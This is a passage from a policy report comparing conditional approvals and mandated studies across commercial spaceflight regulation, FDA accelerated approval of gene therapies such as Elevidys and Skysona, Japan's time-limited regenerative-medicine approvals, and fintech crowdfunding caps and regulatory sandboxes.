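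RAND nevertheless advised Congress in 2023 to let the ban expire and to give the FAA enough money and staff for its new duties. It found that much work remained on voluntary standards, but it saw no sign that the ban itself had helped companies develop them. In a report dated September 29, 2023, the FAA agreed that both the agency and the industry were ready to move to a new safety framework.

The next day, Congress extended the ban until January 2024. The extension was part of a stopgap law, so it was hardly a considered reply to the FAA. Congress extended the ban again in December 2023 and in March and May 2024. In December 2024, it used a defense bill to extend the ban until January 1, 2028, by which time a ban originally set for eight years will have lasted 23. Congress did not order any new reports or updates of the old ones in that bill.

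The ban had a sunset clause each time, so the FAA would have gained the power to propose rules if Congress had done nothing. Congress has renewed the ban eight times. By the dates in the U.S. Code, it lapsed for five days in May 2024, far too short a time for the FAA to propose rules.

### The argument over the ban

Companies argue that early rules would lock in designs before engineers know which are safest. A senior SpaceX executive told the Senate in 2023 that premature rules "risk freezing the industry at an early stage". The Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent* compares the ban with the early years of aviation, when inventors improved aircraft quickly under little regulation. It argues that rules should forbid practices that flights have shown to be unsafe, not those that officials imagine to be dangerous.

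The operators on the FAA's industry advisory committee agreed unanimously that the ban was "crucial". The committee thought the industry would not be ready for regulation until flights were routine, which "could take decades". It also doubted that the FAA had enough staff. Companies have their own reasons to avoid accidents, because a disaster would scare away customers and invite stricter regulation.

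Critics reply that the ban has had long enough to work. The FAA called progress on voluntary standards "not as advanced as expected", and GAO called it slow. The FAA thinks the lack of regulation may be one cause, because companies have less reason to agree on standards when no rule is coming. It proposes rules that set a level of safety and let companies choose how to reach it, which would answer part of SpaceX's objection. RAND noted that companies may hesitate to share information about mishaps because it could help competitors. If so, each company learns mainly from its own flights, and the regulator learns less during the "learning period" than the term implies.

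The critics have the better case on standards, since few have emerged in two decades without rules. The industry is right that flights are infrequent, but that does not justify waiting for a conclusive safety record, which could take a century. Regulators would instead have to rely on engineering analysis and near misses, as NASA does when it assesses a new spacecraft.

The most recent official advice favors the industry. RAND had recommended that the FAA set up a rulemaking committee to gather industry views, and the agency did so in April 2023. Two years later, the committee of company representatives and specialists found no urgent need for a new framework because the industry "remains in an early development phase". The FAA also ended its standing advisory committee in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), the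 agency now has no formal body for receiving industry advice, although it must consider the industry's evolving standards when it writes rules.

Even if Congress lets the ban expire in January 2028, regulation will take time. When the ban was due to end in January 2025, the FAA expected final rules to take effect around April 2028. The same delay after January 2028 would put final rules in about spring 2031. If passengers die on a spaceflight before then, the exception would let the FAA act sooner, though probably in a hurry and under public pressure.

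### Why Congress followed one study and not the other

The National Academies committee recommended that the FAA approve drones faster, and RAND recommended that Congress let the FAA regulate spacecraft. Congress later passed provisions close to the first recommendation and repeatedly did the opposite of the second. A simple explanation is that Congress wanted more flights before it commissioned either study and still wanted them afterwards. The quality of the evidence does not explain the difference, since both studies reported missing data. Congress's preference for more flights fits both cases, but two cases cannot prove that it was the reason, and the spaceflight extensions passed inside much larger bills.

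Neither study limited deployment, but the lack of a finished rule did limit drones. Until the FAA issues that rule, companies need individual permission to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. In spaceflight, the lack of rules instead leaves companies largely free to decide how to protect the people on board.

Congress can more easily justify letting spacecraft passengers fly at their own risk than asking only how to speed up the use of drones. Space tourists read a warning and sign a consent form, but people under a delivery route and pilots who may have to give way to a drone have not agreed to the risk.

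## Gene therapies: approval on condition of later trials

A gene therapy treats a disease by giving a patient's cells new or altered genetic instructions, often a working copy of a gene the patient lacks. Many gene therapies use a modified virus to carry the gene into the cells. Doctors usually give the therapy once, and they cannot remove it afterward.

In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Fayuvi, a gene therapy for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, an inherited disease that destroys children's ability to think and speak. According to FDA (2026), the evidence came from a trial with no control group, in which treated children kept or improved their cognitive abilities, unlike untreated children in older records.

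Companies developing treatments for such rare diseases can find few patients for a trial, and those patients may get worse while it runs. The United States and Japan therefore let companies sell some treatments on early evidence while they gather more. Both countries attach consequences to the later study, whereas Congress attached none to the reports it ordered on drones and spacecraft. The FDA can withdraw its approval if the study fails. In Japan, the permission ends on a set date unless the company shows a benefit.

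### How accelerated approval works

The American form of conditional approval, accelerated approval, dates from 1992, when the FDA wanted to get AIDS drugs to patients sooner. It has four steps:

1. The company shows that its treatment improves an early marker, or surrogate endpoint, such as the size of a tumor or the amount of a protein in muscle. A better marker doesn't always mean that patients feel better or live longer, but the FDA must consider it "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.
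2. The FDA approves the treatment, and the company can start selling it.
3. The company carries out a confirmatory trial, which measures the benefit to patients directly, for example through survival or muscle function.
4. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the approval into an ordinary one, known as traditional approval. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval, or the company can give it up. AJMC (2025) reports that both had happened in the previous five years.

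The FDA does not have to withdraw a gene therapy's approval if the required trial fails. In a June 2024 approval letter to Sarepta Therapeutics, FDA (2024) wrote that in that case "we may withdraw this approval". A failed trial has no legal effect until officials act, so sales continue by default. This makes the trial closer to an advisory study than the phrase "conditional approval" implies.

The Associated Press reports in *Sarepta shares slide again as drugmaker bows to FDA pressure* that forcing a drug off the market can take months or years, so the FDA usually asks companies informally to withdraw it, and they almost always comply. One exception was the maker of Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. A large confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawing its approval in 2020, but the drug remained approved until April 2023.

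### What Congress added in 2007, 2016 and 2022

In 2007 Congress let the FDA order safety studies of medicines already on sale and require changes to their labels when new dangers emerge. Before ordering a study, the agency must find that reports of side effects and its own monitoring system are not enough to assess the risk. These powers address safety risks, so they are little help when a treatment is safe but does not work.

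The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created a faster route for regenerative medicines, including many gene therapies. It also let companies confirm a benefit with patient registries and other records from ordinary care, instead of a new controlled trial. For a disease with a few dozen new patients a year, using such records may be the only practical method. But without random assignment, researchers have more trouble separating the treatment's effects from differences between patients.

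The most important change came in December 2022, when Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must also report their progress every six months, according to RAPS, an association for people who work in drug regulation. Congress also gave the agency a quicker procedure for withdrawing approvals, but withdrawal is still not automatic.

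Starting confirmatory trials early matters because patients have little reason to risk receiving a placebo once their own doctor can prescribe the treatment. The FDA had previously recommended early starts but not required them, according to Reshma Ramachandran, a Yale physician quoted in CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say*.

The FDA imposed the new kind of condition in its 2024 letter to Sarepta. The company had to run a randomized, controlled trial in a specified group of patients, finish it by May 30, 2027, submit the final report six months later and send progress reports about every 180 days. These terms were far more specific than Florida's study clause for self-driving cars, but the FDA still left Sarepta to run the trial itself.

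### Late trials and weak confirmation

In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reviewed the first three decades of accelerated approval. Of 278 approvals between 1992 and 2021, 104 (37%) had incomplete confirmatory trials, according to MedPath's *FDA Watchdog Report Reveals One-Third of Accelerated Approval Drugs Lack Confirmatory Trial*. But the FDA had granted 70 of the 278 approvals in 2020 and 2021, and many of the trials for those approvals were not yet due.

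HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 35 of the 104 approvals had at least one trial past its original completion date. Medical Economics reported in *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag* that four companies were more than five years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programs, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

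A count of trials overdue on a given day leaves out those that companies finished late. That may be one reason a later study in *JAMA Health Forum*, which RAPS reported, found delays in about half of confirmatory studies. The inspector general also looked only at the FDA's drug center, as RAPS notes in *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*. A separate center regulates gene therapies, so the figures can guide expectations for gene therapy trials but don't measure how those trials have gone.

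A finished trial may still fail to show that patients benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals granted to cancer drugs more than five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life in only 20 cases, but the FDA had converted 29 to traditional approval, so at least nine gained it without that evidence. Early markers are often poor substitutes for evidence of benefit. CenterWatch cites an analysis which found that only one of 15 markers used in cancer trials from 2005 to 2022 correlated strongly with survival.

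The inspector general later reviewed how the FDA made 24 of its accelerated approval decisions and found problems in three of them (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025). The three involved an Alzheimer's drug, the active ingredient of Makena, and eteplirsen, a Sarepta drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Policy & Medicine, *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab*, 2025). The FDA approved eteplirsen in 2016, and in August 2026 Sarepta was still selling it under accelerated approval, with its benefit unconfirmed (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026).

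### Elevidys: a wider approval after a failed trial

Duchenne muscular dystrophy almost always affects boys. Those who have it cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and they gradually lose the ability to walk and then to breathe. The accelerated approval of Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for the disease, was one of the most disputed of recent years.

Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA center that regulates gene therapies, decided both of the main approvals of Elevidys. Marks explains in *Center Director Decisional Memo* that the dystrophin gene is too large for the virus to carry. Elevidys therefore delivers a shortened gene, which produces a protein about a third of the normal size. Sarepta took the idea from people with a milder disease, Becker muscular dystrophy, some of whom have only modest symptoms despite lacking large parts of the gene.

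In June 2023 the FDA granted the treatment accelerated approval for boys aged 4 and 5 who could still walk. Treated boys had produced the shortened protein, but a placebo-controlled trial with 41 participants had not shown a significant improvement in movement. Marks overruled other FDA reviewers to approve it, BioPharma Dive reported.

The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, met the main aim of the 2022 law because it was well under way before the approval and ended less than three months afterwards. Researchers gave Elevidys to 63 boys aged 4 to 7 and a placebo to 62 others, then scored their movement on a 34-point scale covering tasks such as standing, jumping and climbing a step. The trial was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an average benefit of 2.2 points after a year.

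FDA's *Office Director Memorandum* reports that treated boys gained 2.57 points and the others gained 1.92, a difference of 0.65. Chance could easily explain that gap (p = 0.24). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.45 to 1.74, so the trial also gave good evidence against a benefit as large as 2.2 points.

Sarepta asked for a wider approval anyway. Before it applied, its chief executive said FDA leaders had seen the main results and were "open to such label expansion" if the full data supported it, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Fails Confirmatory Trial for DMD Therapy, Still Eyes Label Expansion*.

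The FDA's reviewers recommended refusing the application, but Marks overruled them again, relying mainly on the trial's secondary measures. Treated boys improved more than the placebo group by 0.64 seconds in getting up from the floor, 0.42 seconds in covering 10 meters and 0.36 seconds in climbing four steps. The FDA had previously approved other Duchenne drugs based on timed tests like these. However, the difference on the 100-meter test was not significant.

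The reviewers replied that the trial's designers had not corrected for the number of measures they compared. A useless treatment put through eight independent tests has about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one result that looks significant at the usual 5% level. This justifies caution, but it doesn't fully explain the timed results. EMBARK had eight secondary measures of how well the boys functioned, and the two strongest results had p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0048. Both stay below 0.05 when multiplied by eight, which is a strict correction. Elevidys therefore probably helps boys who can walk, though not by much.

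Marks argued that even small gains could matter, since they might decide whether a child can still climb stairs. He compared the results with published estimates of the smallest change that makes a difference to patients. The gain in running or walking speed fell short, at 0.17 meters per second against a threshold of 0.212, while the gains in rising and climbing exceeded their thresholds. (The memo prints the gain in rising as 0.4 per second, with a confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.07. The correct figure is presumably 0.04, which would still exceed the threshold of 0.023.)

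The evidence was much weaker for patients who could no longer walk. EMBARK included none, and Sarepta had data on only eight, from another study that had no control group. Marks reasoned that raising levels of the shortened protein should help them because it seemed to help boys who could walk. But only 17 treated boys in EMBARK had provided muscle samples for measuring the protein. Marks saw a moderate correlation between their protein levels and their results on two of the timed tests. Lola Fashoyin-Aje, the FDA official who wrote the office director's memo, thought the analyses appeared to contradict him but were too limited to settle the question.

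On June 20, 2024, the FDA gave Elevidys traditional approval for patients aged 4 or older who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. It also recorded the 2023 study requirement as fulfilled, because Sarepta had completed the EMBARK trial as required. Marks made a separate judgment that the trial had verified a benefit.

Fashoyin-Aje had wanted to explore another controlled trial in the boys most likely to benefit, but she warned that the broad approval made this "highly infeasible". Patients' families had wanted the broad approval. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy welcomed the decision in *PPMD Applauds FDA Decision to Expand ELEVIDYS Label* (2024), while the consumer group Public Citizen criticized the "weak clinical evidence" for the treatment.

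### The deaths and the restrictions of 2025

By June 2025, two boys who could not walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. An adult also died of acute liver failure after receiving another Sarepta gene therapy in a trial for a related disease, limb-girdle muscular dystrophy (AABB, *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths*, 2025). Both treatments used the same type of virus to deliver genes.

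| Date | New evidence | What happened to Elevidys |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Treated boys make the shortened protein | Accelerated approval for walking boys aged 4 and 5 |
| June 2024 | EMBARK misses its main endpoint | Approval for all patients aged 4 or older |
| June and July 2025 | Three deaths from liver failure after Sarepta gene therapies | Pauses in shipments, with no change to the approval |
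| November 2025 | FDA review of the liver injuries | Approval ends for patients who cannot walk |

In June 2025, Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who could not walk. In July, the FDA asked it to stop all shipments. The company refused at first but agreed within days, saying it needed a good working relationship with the agency, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*. A week later, the FDA concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy was unrelated to the treatment and recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk, as Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy told families in *Sarepta to Resume ELEVIDYS Shipments to Ambulatory Patients* (2025).

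The legal restriction came on November 14, 2025, when the FDA added its most prominent type of warning to the label and limited the approval to patients aged 4 or older who can walk (FDA, 2025). The agency used a power over safety labels that it has had since 2007. In its letter to Sarepta, it gave the liver failures as the reason and did not mention the confirmatory trial in patients who could not walk, which was not due to finish until 2027 (FDA, 2025).

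The deaths, not the EMBARK results, therefore led to the restrictions on Elevidys. If the failed trial had been binding, it might have prevented one of the deaths. The FDA wrote that its reports of fatal liver failure in Duchenne patients came from both a clinical trial and ordinary medical use. Without the 2024 expansion, the patient treated outside the trial would probably not have received Elevidys, although the trial participant might have.

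The reviewers had not predicted the liver failures either. They objected to the evidence of benefit but considered the known risks acceptable. They had data on so few patients who could not walk that they had little chance of finding a rare danger. If a treatment killed one patient in 20, a study of eight patients would have about a two-in-three chance of recording no deaths.

The FDA also ordered a new safety study, which must follow at least 200 treated patients for a year or more and end by October 2029. If none of the 200 develops liver failure, the true risk is probably below about 1.5%. The study will provide little evidence of whether Elevidys works, because it has no placebo group.

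Long-term evidence of benefit will be hard to get. The placebo group also received Elevidys after the first year of EMBARK, so Sarepta had to compare its three-year results with those of patients outside the trial (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026). Matching patients by age, steroid use and early test scores makes the comparison fairer, but the groups may still differ in ways that nobody measured.

Sarepta is also trying to win back the approval it lost. It is adding sirolimus to the treatment of about 25 patients who cannot walk, to suppress the immune reaction that may damage the liver, according to Sarepta Therapeutics' *Sarepta Announces that Screening and Enrollment are Underway in ENDEAVOR Cohort 8* (2026). The company expects the first results from the full group in early 2027. The study is small, but it exposes only a few closely watched patients to the risk of liver damage.

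### Skysona and the cancers that took years to appear

Skysona is a gene therapy for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys brain tissue in boys. Doctors remove blood stem cells from the patient, use a virus to insert a working gene into the cells' DNA, and return them. The insertion can disturb nearby genes that control cell growth, which may lead to blood cancer that long follow-up can detect.

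The FDA granted Skysona accelerated approval in September 2022, mainly on evidence that treated boys survived for two years without major disabilities. Its maker, Bluebird Bio, had to provide longer follow-up of the boys in its trials. By the time of approval, three of the 67 boys had developed a blood cancer or a precancerous condition, and the label carried a warning. The number rose to seven by 2024 and to ten, or 15%, by 2025.

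Doctors had diagnosed the first seven cases between 14 and 92 months after treatment, so a two-year study would have missed some of them. Without organized follow-up, a doctor who found leukemia in a teenager might not have connected it to an infusion seven years earlier.

In August 2025 the FDA limited Skysona to boys who have no matched donor for a stem cell transplant, the main alternative. A transplant from a matched donor is safer, but boys without such a donor may still be better off with Skysona. The FDA narrowed the approval because follow-up data showed cancers in children who had already received the treatment. It again had to decide to act, since nothing in the approval would have ended it automatically.

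### Japan's approvals with an end date

A Japanese law that took effect in November 2014 allows temporary approval of regenerative products, which include gene therapies and treatments that use living cells. Once early trials suggest that a product is safe and probably works, the health ministry can approve it for up to seven years. The company can sell it during that time, usually with public insurance paying most of the cost, but must collect more evidence and apply again before the term ends. If the company does not apply, or cannot persuade the ministry, the approval lapses.

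Japan has enforced the kind of expiring permission that supporters of staged authorization recommend. HeartSheet, made by Terumo, was a sheet of cells grown from a patient's thigh muscle that surgeons placed on the failing heart. The health ministry approved it in September 2015 after a trial with seven patients. Terumo then had five years to compare 60 treated patients with 120 others. When it could not enroll patients fast enough, the ministry gave it three more years. In July 2024 an expert panel concluded that the results did not show a benefit, and Terumo gave up the product.

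Collategene, Japan's first homegrown gene therapy, had a similar outcome. It was an injection of DNA meant to grow new blood vessels and heal leg ulcers in people with blocked arteries. In March 2019, the ministry approved it for five years. Its maker, AnGes, applied for full approval in 2023 but withdrew the application in June 2024 because its follow-up study had not reproduced the benefit from earlier trials.

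Both products came off the market because the law required the companies to prove a benefit and they failed to do so, not because of an accident or scandal. Few other mandated studies of any technology have led so directly to the loss of a permission.

But HeartSheet kept its approval for almost nine years on evidence from seven patients, partly because the ministry extended the deadline. Patients had open-heart surgery to receive a treatment that nobody could show worked. No product had moved from conditional to full approval by the end of 2024, ten years after the law took effect. This may be because the ministry was conditionally approving weak products, or because companies were running studies too small to detect a real benefit.

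Stemirac suggests how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. For this treatment, doctors grow stem cells from the bone marrow of a patient with a recent spinal cord injury and infuse them back into the patient. The ministry approved Stemirac in December 2018 after a trial in which 12 of 13 patients improved by at least one grade on a standard scale. But the trial had no control group, and people with such injuries often recover partly on their own. Ten outside specialists told the journal *Nature* that the approval was premature. The ministry gave the manufacturer, Nipro, seven years to gather better evidence. But a patient who can buy the treatment has little reason to join an untreated comparison group, so Nipro had to find its comparison patients elsewhere.

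Japan has continued to approve treatments on similar terms. In May 2025, more than a year after EMBARK missed its main endpoint, Japan granted Elevidys a conditional, time-limited approval for boys aged 3 to 7 who can walk. This includes three-year-olds, for whom Marks had found too little safety data. Japanese boys will lose access when the term ends unless the ministry finds that the treatment works, whereas American boys can go on receiving it unless the FDA intervenes.

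In March 2026 Japan approved the first treatments made from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells that scientists have returned to a flexible, embryo-like state. Amchepry replaces brain cells lost in Parkinson's disease, and ReHeart is a patch of heart muscle cells for severe heart failure. Amchepry's main trial had seven patients and ReHeart's had eight. Both approvals are conditional and time-limited, so the companies still have to show that the treatments work. ReHeart resembles HeartSheet in its use and the size of its first trial, although the cells are different.

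### Can patients afford to wait?

The case for conditional approval is strongest for people with fatal diseases. Boys with Duchenne lose muscle that no later treatment is likely to restore, and their median life expectancy is 41 even with the best care. Marks argued that Elevidys might slow or prevent irreversible decline while better treatments were in development. A patient facing certain decline may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse.

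The time saved by conditional approval varies widely. For the youngest boys, it brought Elevidys to market less than seven months before Sarepta submitted EMBARK's final report. Some of them would have lost little by waiting, though others might have lost abilities in that time. Patients who could not walk faced a wait of more than three years for their own trial. They had the strongest reason not to wait, but the evidence of benefit was weakest for them, and both known deaths occurred in this group.

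Taking an unproven gene therapy can also prevent a patient from receiving a better one later. Patients who receive a virus-based treatment develop antibodies to the virus, which usually make a second dose, or another therapy that uses a similar virus, unsafe or ineffective. EMBARK excluded boys with high levels of these antibodies. The FDA can withdraw an approval, but a boy who has had Elevidys may not be able to switch to whatever replaces it. Deploying first is therefore largely irreversible for that patient. Because a better therapy may become available, waiting has some value even when the disease is getting worse.

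Elevidys is also expensive, with a list price of $3.2 million a dose, according to The Medical Letter. Insurers and public programs pay most of this, so other people are paying for a treatment whose main trial failed. Japan's public insurance also paid for HeartSheet and Collategene. Charging a lower price until the company confirms the benefit would share the risk more fairly and give the company a reason to finish its trial, but it might discourage investment in treatments for rare diseases.

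Evidence is also harder to collect once a therapy is on sale, which is the main reason to start trials early. Sarepta's EMBARK trial suggests that starting early solves only part of the problem. The trial was well designed and finished on time, but the FDA then had complete discretion over how to respond to its disappointing result. How the agency uses that discretion can change with its leadership. Marks left in 2025, and share prices of gene therapy companies rose on news that his successor, Vinay Prasad, was leaving too, according to BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy*. The same outlet linked uniQure's renewed plan to seek approval for a gene therapy to "major shifts at FDA".

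A country could combine the American practice of starting a randomized trial before approval with Japan's automatic end date. Companies would have to produce good evidence quickly, and regulators would have to justify keeping a treatment on sale after a failed trial. But patients would lose some treatments that work. Under a strict version of that rule, Elevidys might have left the US market in 2024, even for boys who can walk, whom it probably helps a little.

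The FDA now faces a similar choice about two of Sarepta's older Duchenne drugs, Amondys 45 and Vyondys 53. Their confirmatory trial missed its main endpoint, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Announces Completion of ESSENCE Trial* (2025). Sarepta has asked the agency to convert both to traditional approval, and by August 2026 the FDA had accepted the applications for review.

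## Fintech: sandboxes, crowdfunding and stablecoins

Financial technology (fintech) includes online services for lending, investing and making payments. Lawmakers can limit these services more precisely than they can limit a gene therapy, by capping how many customers a firm serves or how much money each customer puts at risk. A firm can also often repay a customer who loses money. Several fintech authorizations included both a cap and a study, so the effects of the two can be compared.

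### Peer-to-peer lending: a study that left the rules alone

In peer-to-peer lending, individuals lend money to strangers through a website. On the two main American sites, Prosper and LendingClub, lenders bought notes for as little as $25. Each note was tied to a particular loan, and the lender lost money if the borrower did not repay.

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis, Congress ordered GAO to report on the federal regulation of person-to-person lending. The order did not authorize the lending websites, which were already operating. Existing securities law had interrupted the industry almost two years earlier. Prosper opened in November 2005 and had arranged about $176 million in loans by September 2008, according to GAO's *Person-To-Person Lending* (2011). It then suspended operations to register its notes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC),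 the federal agency that protects investors. After reopening in July 2009, it arranged about $2 million in loans a month, down from about $5 million. LendingClub stopped selling notes for about six months in 2008 for the same reason.

GAO published its report on July 7, 2011, two weeks early, as the trade blogger Renton (2011) noted in *Long Awaited Government Report on P2P Lending Released*. The companies supplied the lending figures, and GAO judged the figures reliable after reading the companies' audited accounts and interviewing their executives. GAO found few signs of harm to borrowers. Of the more than 6 million complaints the Federal Trade Commission had received in five years, 29 were about peer-to-peer lending. But the industry was still small, with about 63,000 loans on the two sites.

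Lenders had more reason to worry, because Prosper and LendingClub calculated loan performance and returns differently, which made the two hard to compare. Lenders might also have trouble recovering their money if a website went bankrupt, because they had no direct claim on the borrowers' loans. SEC staff told GAO that writing a rule to standardize the figures would take a lot of staff time for a problem that affected only two companies.

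GAO set out two options. Congress could keep the existing system, in which securities regulators protected lenders and banking and consumer agencies protected borrowers. Congress could also exempt the websites from federal securities law and make a single agency, such as the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, responsible for both groups. GAO listed the advantages and disadvantages of each option but did not choose between them. The federal and state agencies it consulted also declined to say which was better. Renton had written in *New Government Report Coming on P2P Lending* (2010) that GAO would have to offer recommendations, and he was "a bit disappointed" with the result.

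Congress never adopted the second option. Its inaction left a restriction in place, whereas inaction on self-driving cars in Florida would have left a permission in place. Companies still had to register their notes, and 20 states had not yet approved either company's application in 2011. One former executive told GAO that state requirements were a key reason the company had left the market. The burden was probably heaviest for newcomers, since Prosper and LendingClub had built their customer bases before they registered.

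GAO had warned that new problems could emerge if the industry grew dramatically, especially if institutions replaced individuals as the main lenders. Congress had not ordered a second study, so nobody had a duty to check whether that happened. A one-time report on a young industry can become outdated within a few years, even if it arrives early.

### Crowdfunding: a review that helped raise the cap

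Equity crowdfunding lets small companies sell shares and other securities to the public online without the full registration that securities law normally requires. Congress authorized it in the JOBS Act of April 2012, but companies could not use it until the SEC's rules took effect in May 2016. The act let each company raise up to $1 million in 12 months, limited how much each person could invest, and required companies to sell through a registered broker or website.

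When the SEC adopted its crowdfunding rules in 2015, it also told its staff to report on how the rules affected fundraising and investor protection. The report was due within three years of the rules taking effect, according to an SEC press release. It is dated June 18, 2019, about a month after that deadline.

The staff found that companies had raised only $108 million by the end of 2018 and a typical offering raised less than the cap, which an inflation adjustment had raised to $1.07 million. *Let the Fundraising Begin*, by the law firm Rimon, cites the report's estimate that only 29 of about 1,351 offerings had reached that amount.

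These figures can support arguments for or against a higher cap. Only about 2% of offerings reached the cap, which suggests that few companies needed a higher one. But those 29 offerings raised at least $31 million, more than a quarter of all the money raised. The count also leaves out companies that never tried crowdfunding because they needed more than $1.07 million.

In November 2020 the SEC cited the staff report among its reasons for loosening the limits. The changes took effect in March 2021.

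| Limit over 12 months | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Amount a company may raise | $1.07 million | $5 million |
| Amount an accredited investor may invest | Same formula as for other investors | No limit |
| Amount other investors may invest | 5% or 10% of income or net worth, whichever is lower | 5% or 10% of income or net worth, whichever is higher |

Accredited investors are people whom the SEC considers able to protect themselves, mainly because of their income or wealth. For everyone else, the change was larger than it looks. Someone with an income of $100,000 and a net worth of $20,000 could previously invest up to $2,200 a year, the lowest limit under the old rule. The new rule raised that person's limit to $5,000, a quarter of their net worth.

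The SEC's summary of the staff report in the 2020 rule covers the amounts companies raised but not how investors fared. Several groups objected that there was no compelling evidence for a higher cap. Others, including the American Bar Association, wanted the SEC to first make sure that companies were obeying the existing rules. Mercer Bullard, a law professor, had examined 362 offerings from the first 13 months of crowdfunding and found that almost half of the companies failed to file complete financial statements of the required standard. Barely a quarter of those that owed two annual reports had filed both, and fewer than 15% had reported on time how much they raised.

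The SEC acknowledged the concerns about compliance and responded by reminding companies and websites of their obligations. It kept the requirement for audited accounts in larger offerings. Congress had set the cap at $1 million in the statute, but the SEC raised it fivefold without a new law, using a general power to exempt transactions from the Securities Act.

Most companies still raise far less than the new cap allows. In *Analysis of Crowdfunding Under the JOBS Act*, SEC economists Huang and Ivanov (2025) counted 3,869 offerings that reported raising money by the end of 2024. They raised about $1.3 billion in total, with a median of $113,000. The cap does influence how much companies seek. The maximum amounts they sought clustered around $1 million before the change and around $5 million afterwards.

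The industry now wants a cap of $20 million. Alois (2026) reports in *There Are Other Changes Needed If Reg CF Funding Cap Is Raised* that participants at a recent SEC advisory committee meeting firmly supported the increase, and calls the original $1 million cap "unworkable". A higher cap would help a few ambitious companies and the websites that earn fees from them. Huang and Ivanov found that only about one company in seven had recorded a profit before its offering, so the SEC would have good reason to find out how early investors have done before raising the cap.

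### How regulatory sandboxes work

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms serve a small number of real customers under supervision before they get full permission. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, created the first one in 2015. Parliament did not order it, but the FCA has a mandate to promote effective competition (McKee and Troullinou, *Innovation*, 2022), and new firms are one source of competition.

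Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) describe four steps in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*:

1. A firm applies with a plan for testing its product. The plan must include ways to protect customers and compensate them if necessary.
2. The FCA chooses firms that offer a genuine innovation, would benefit British consumers and need its help. Each gets a case officer.
3. The firm receives a restricted authorization and tests the product on a limited set of customers, usually for six months, while reporting regularly to the FCA.
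4. The firm submits a final report and leaves the sandbox. It can then apply for full permission, change its business, or agree with the FCA that it needs no permission.

The FCA admitted 118 firms to its sandbox in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. Each firm's final report resembles a mandated study, but the firm is reporting on its own product. The default rule is stricter than in most of the earlier cases, because a firm that needs authorization cannot automatically continue when the test ends.

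Arizona wrote the limits of its sandbox into a 2018 law, the first of its kind in an American state. The law let the attorney general admit firms that would otherwise need a state license. A firm can test a product for up to two years on no more than 10,000 Arizona residents, or 17,500 if it shows enough capital and adequate risk controls. It then needs an ordinary license to continue, though it can ask for up to another year to obtain one. The program ends in July 2028 unless legislators renew it.

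A cap on the number of customers limits the total loss but not how much each customer can lose. If 10,000 customers could each lose $500, their combined losses could reach $5 million. If each could lose $50,000 in savings, the total could reach $500 million under the same cap. Customer caps therefore work best alongside limits on how much each customer can stake, like those used in crowdfunding.

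### What the sandbox evaluations measured

Cornelli and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, studied whether the British sandbox helped firms raise money. They examined investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019 for 56 young firms that entered it. Because the firms entered at different dates, the team could compare those already in the sandbox with those that would join later. After entering, a firm raised about 15% more, or roughly $700,000 for an average deal. Its chance of raising money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The team also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms outside it and again found an increase of about 15%.

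The change in probability is easier to interpret than the 15%. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of the quarters, and Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the resulting percentage depends partly on the unit of money. They got similar results with methods better suited to such data.

The increase came soon after entry and faded within about two years. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission reassures investors who know little about a firm. The sandbox also seems to reduce the cost of dealing with regulation, since firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less from admission.

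Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) reached a less favorable conclusion in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*. They paired each sandbox company with another high-growth company from the same industry and founding year, producing 46 pairs for company size and 38 for fundraising. Sandbox companies had about 22 employees on average, compared with 11 for the others, and raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8%. But the sandbox companies were already raising money in 19.6% of quarters before they entered, compared with 16.2% afterwards, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that the FCA attracted or selected stronger companies without making them grow faster.

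The disagreement between the two studies may be smaller than it looks. Hellmann and colleagues' estimate is based on only 38 pairs, and its margin of error is wide enough to include the gain of 3.1 percentage points that Cornelli and colleagues found. Hellmann and colleagues also found that more companies started up and raised money in an industry in the year after the FCA admitted a firm from that industry to its sandbox. Other companies may have copied what the FCA had accepted, or the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow anyway.

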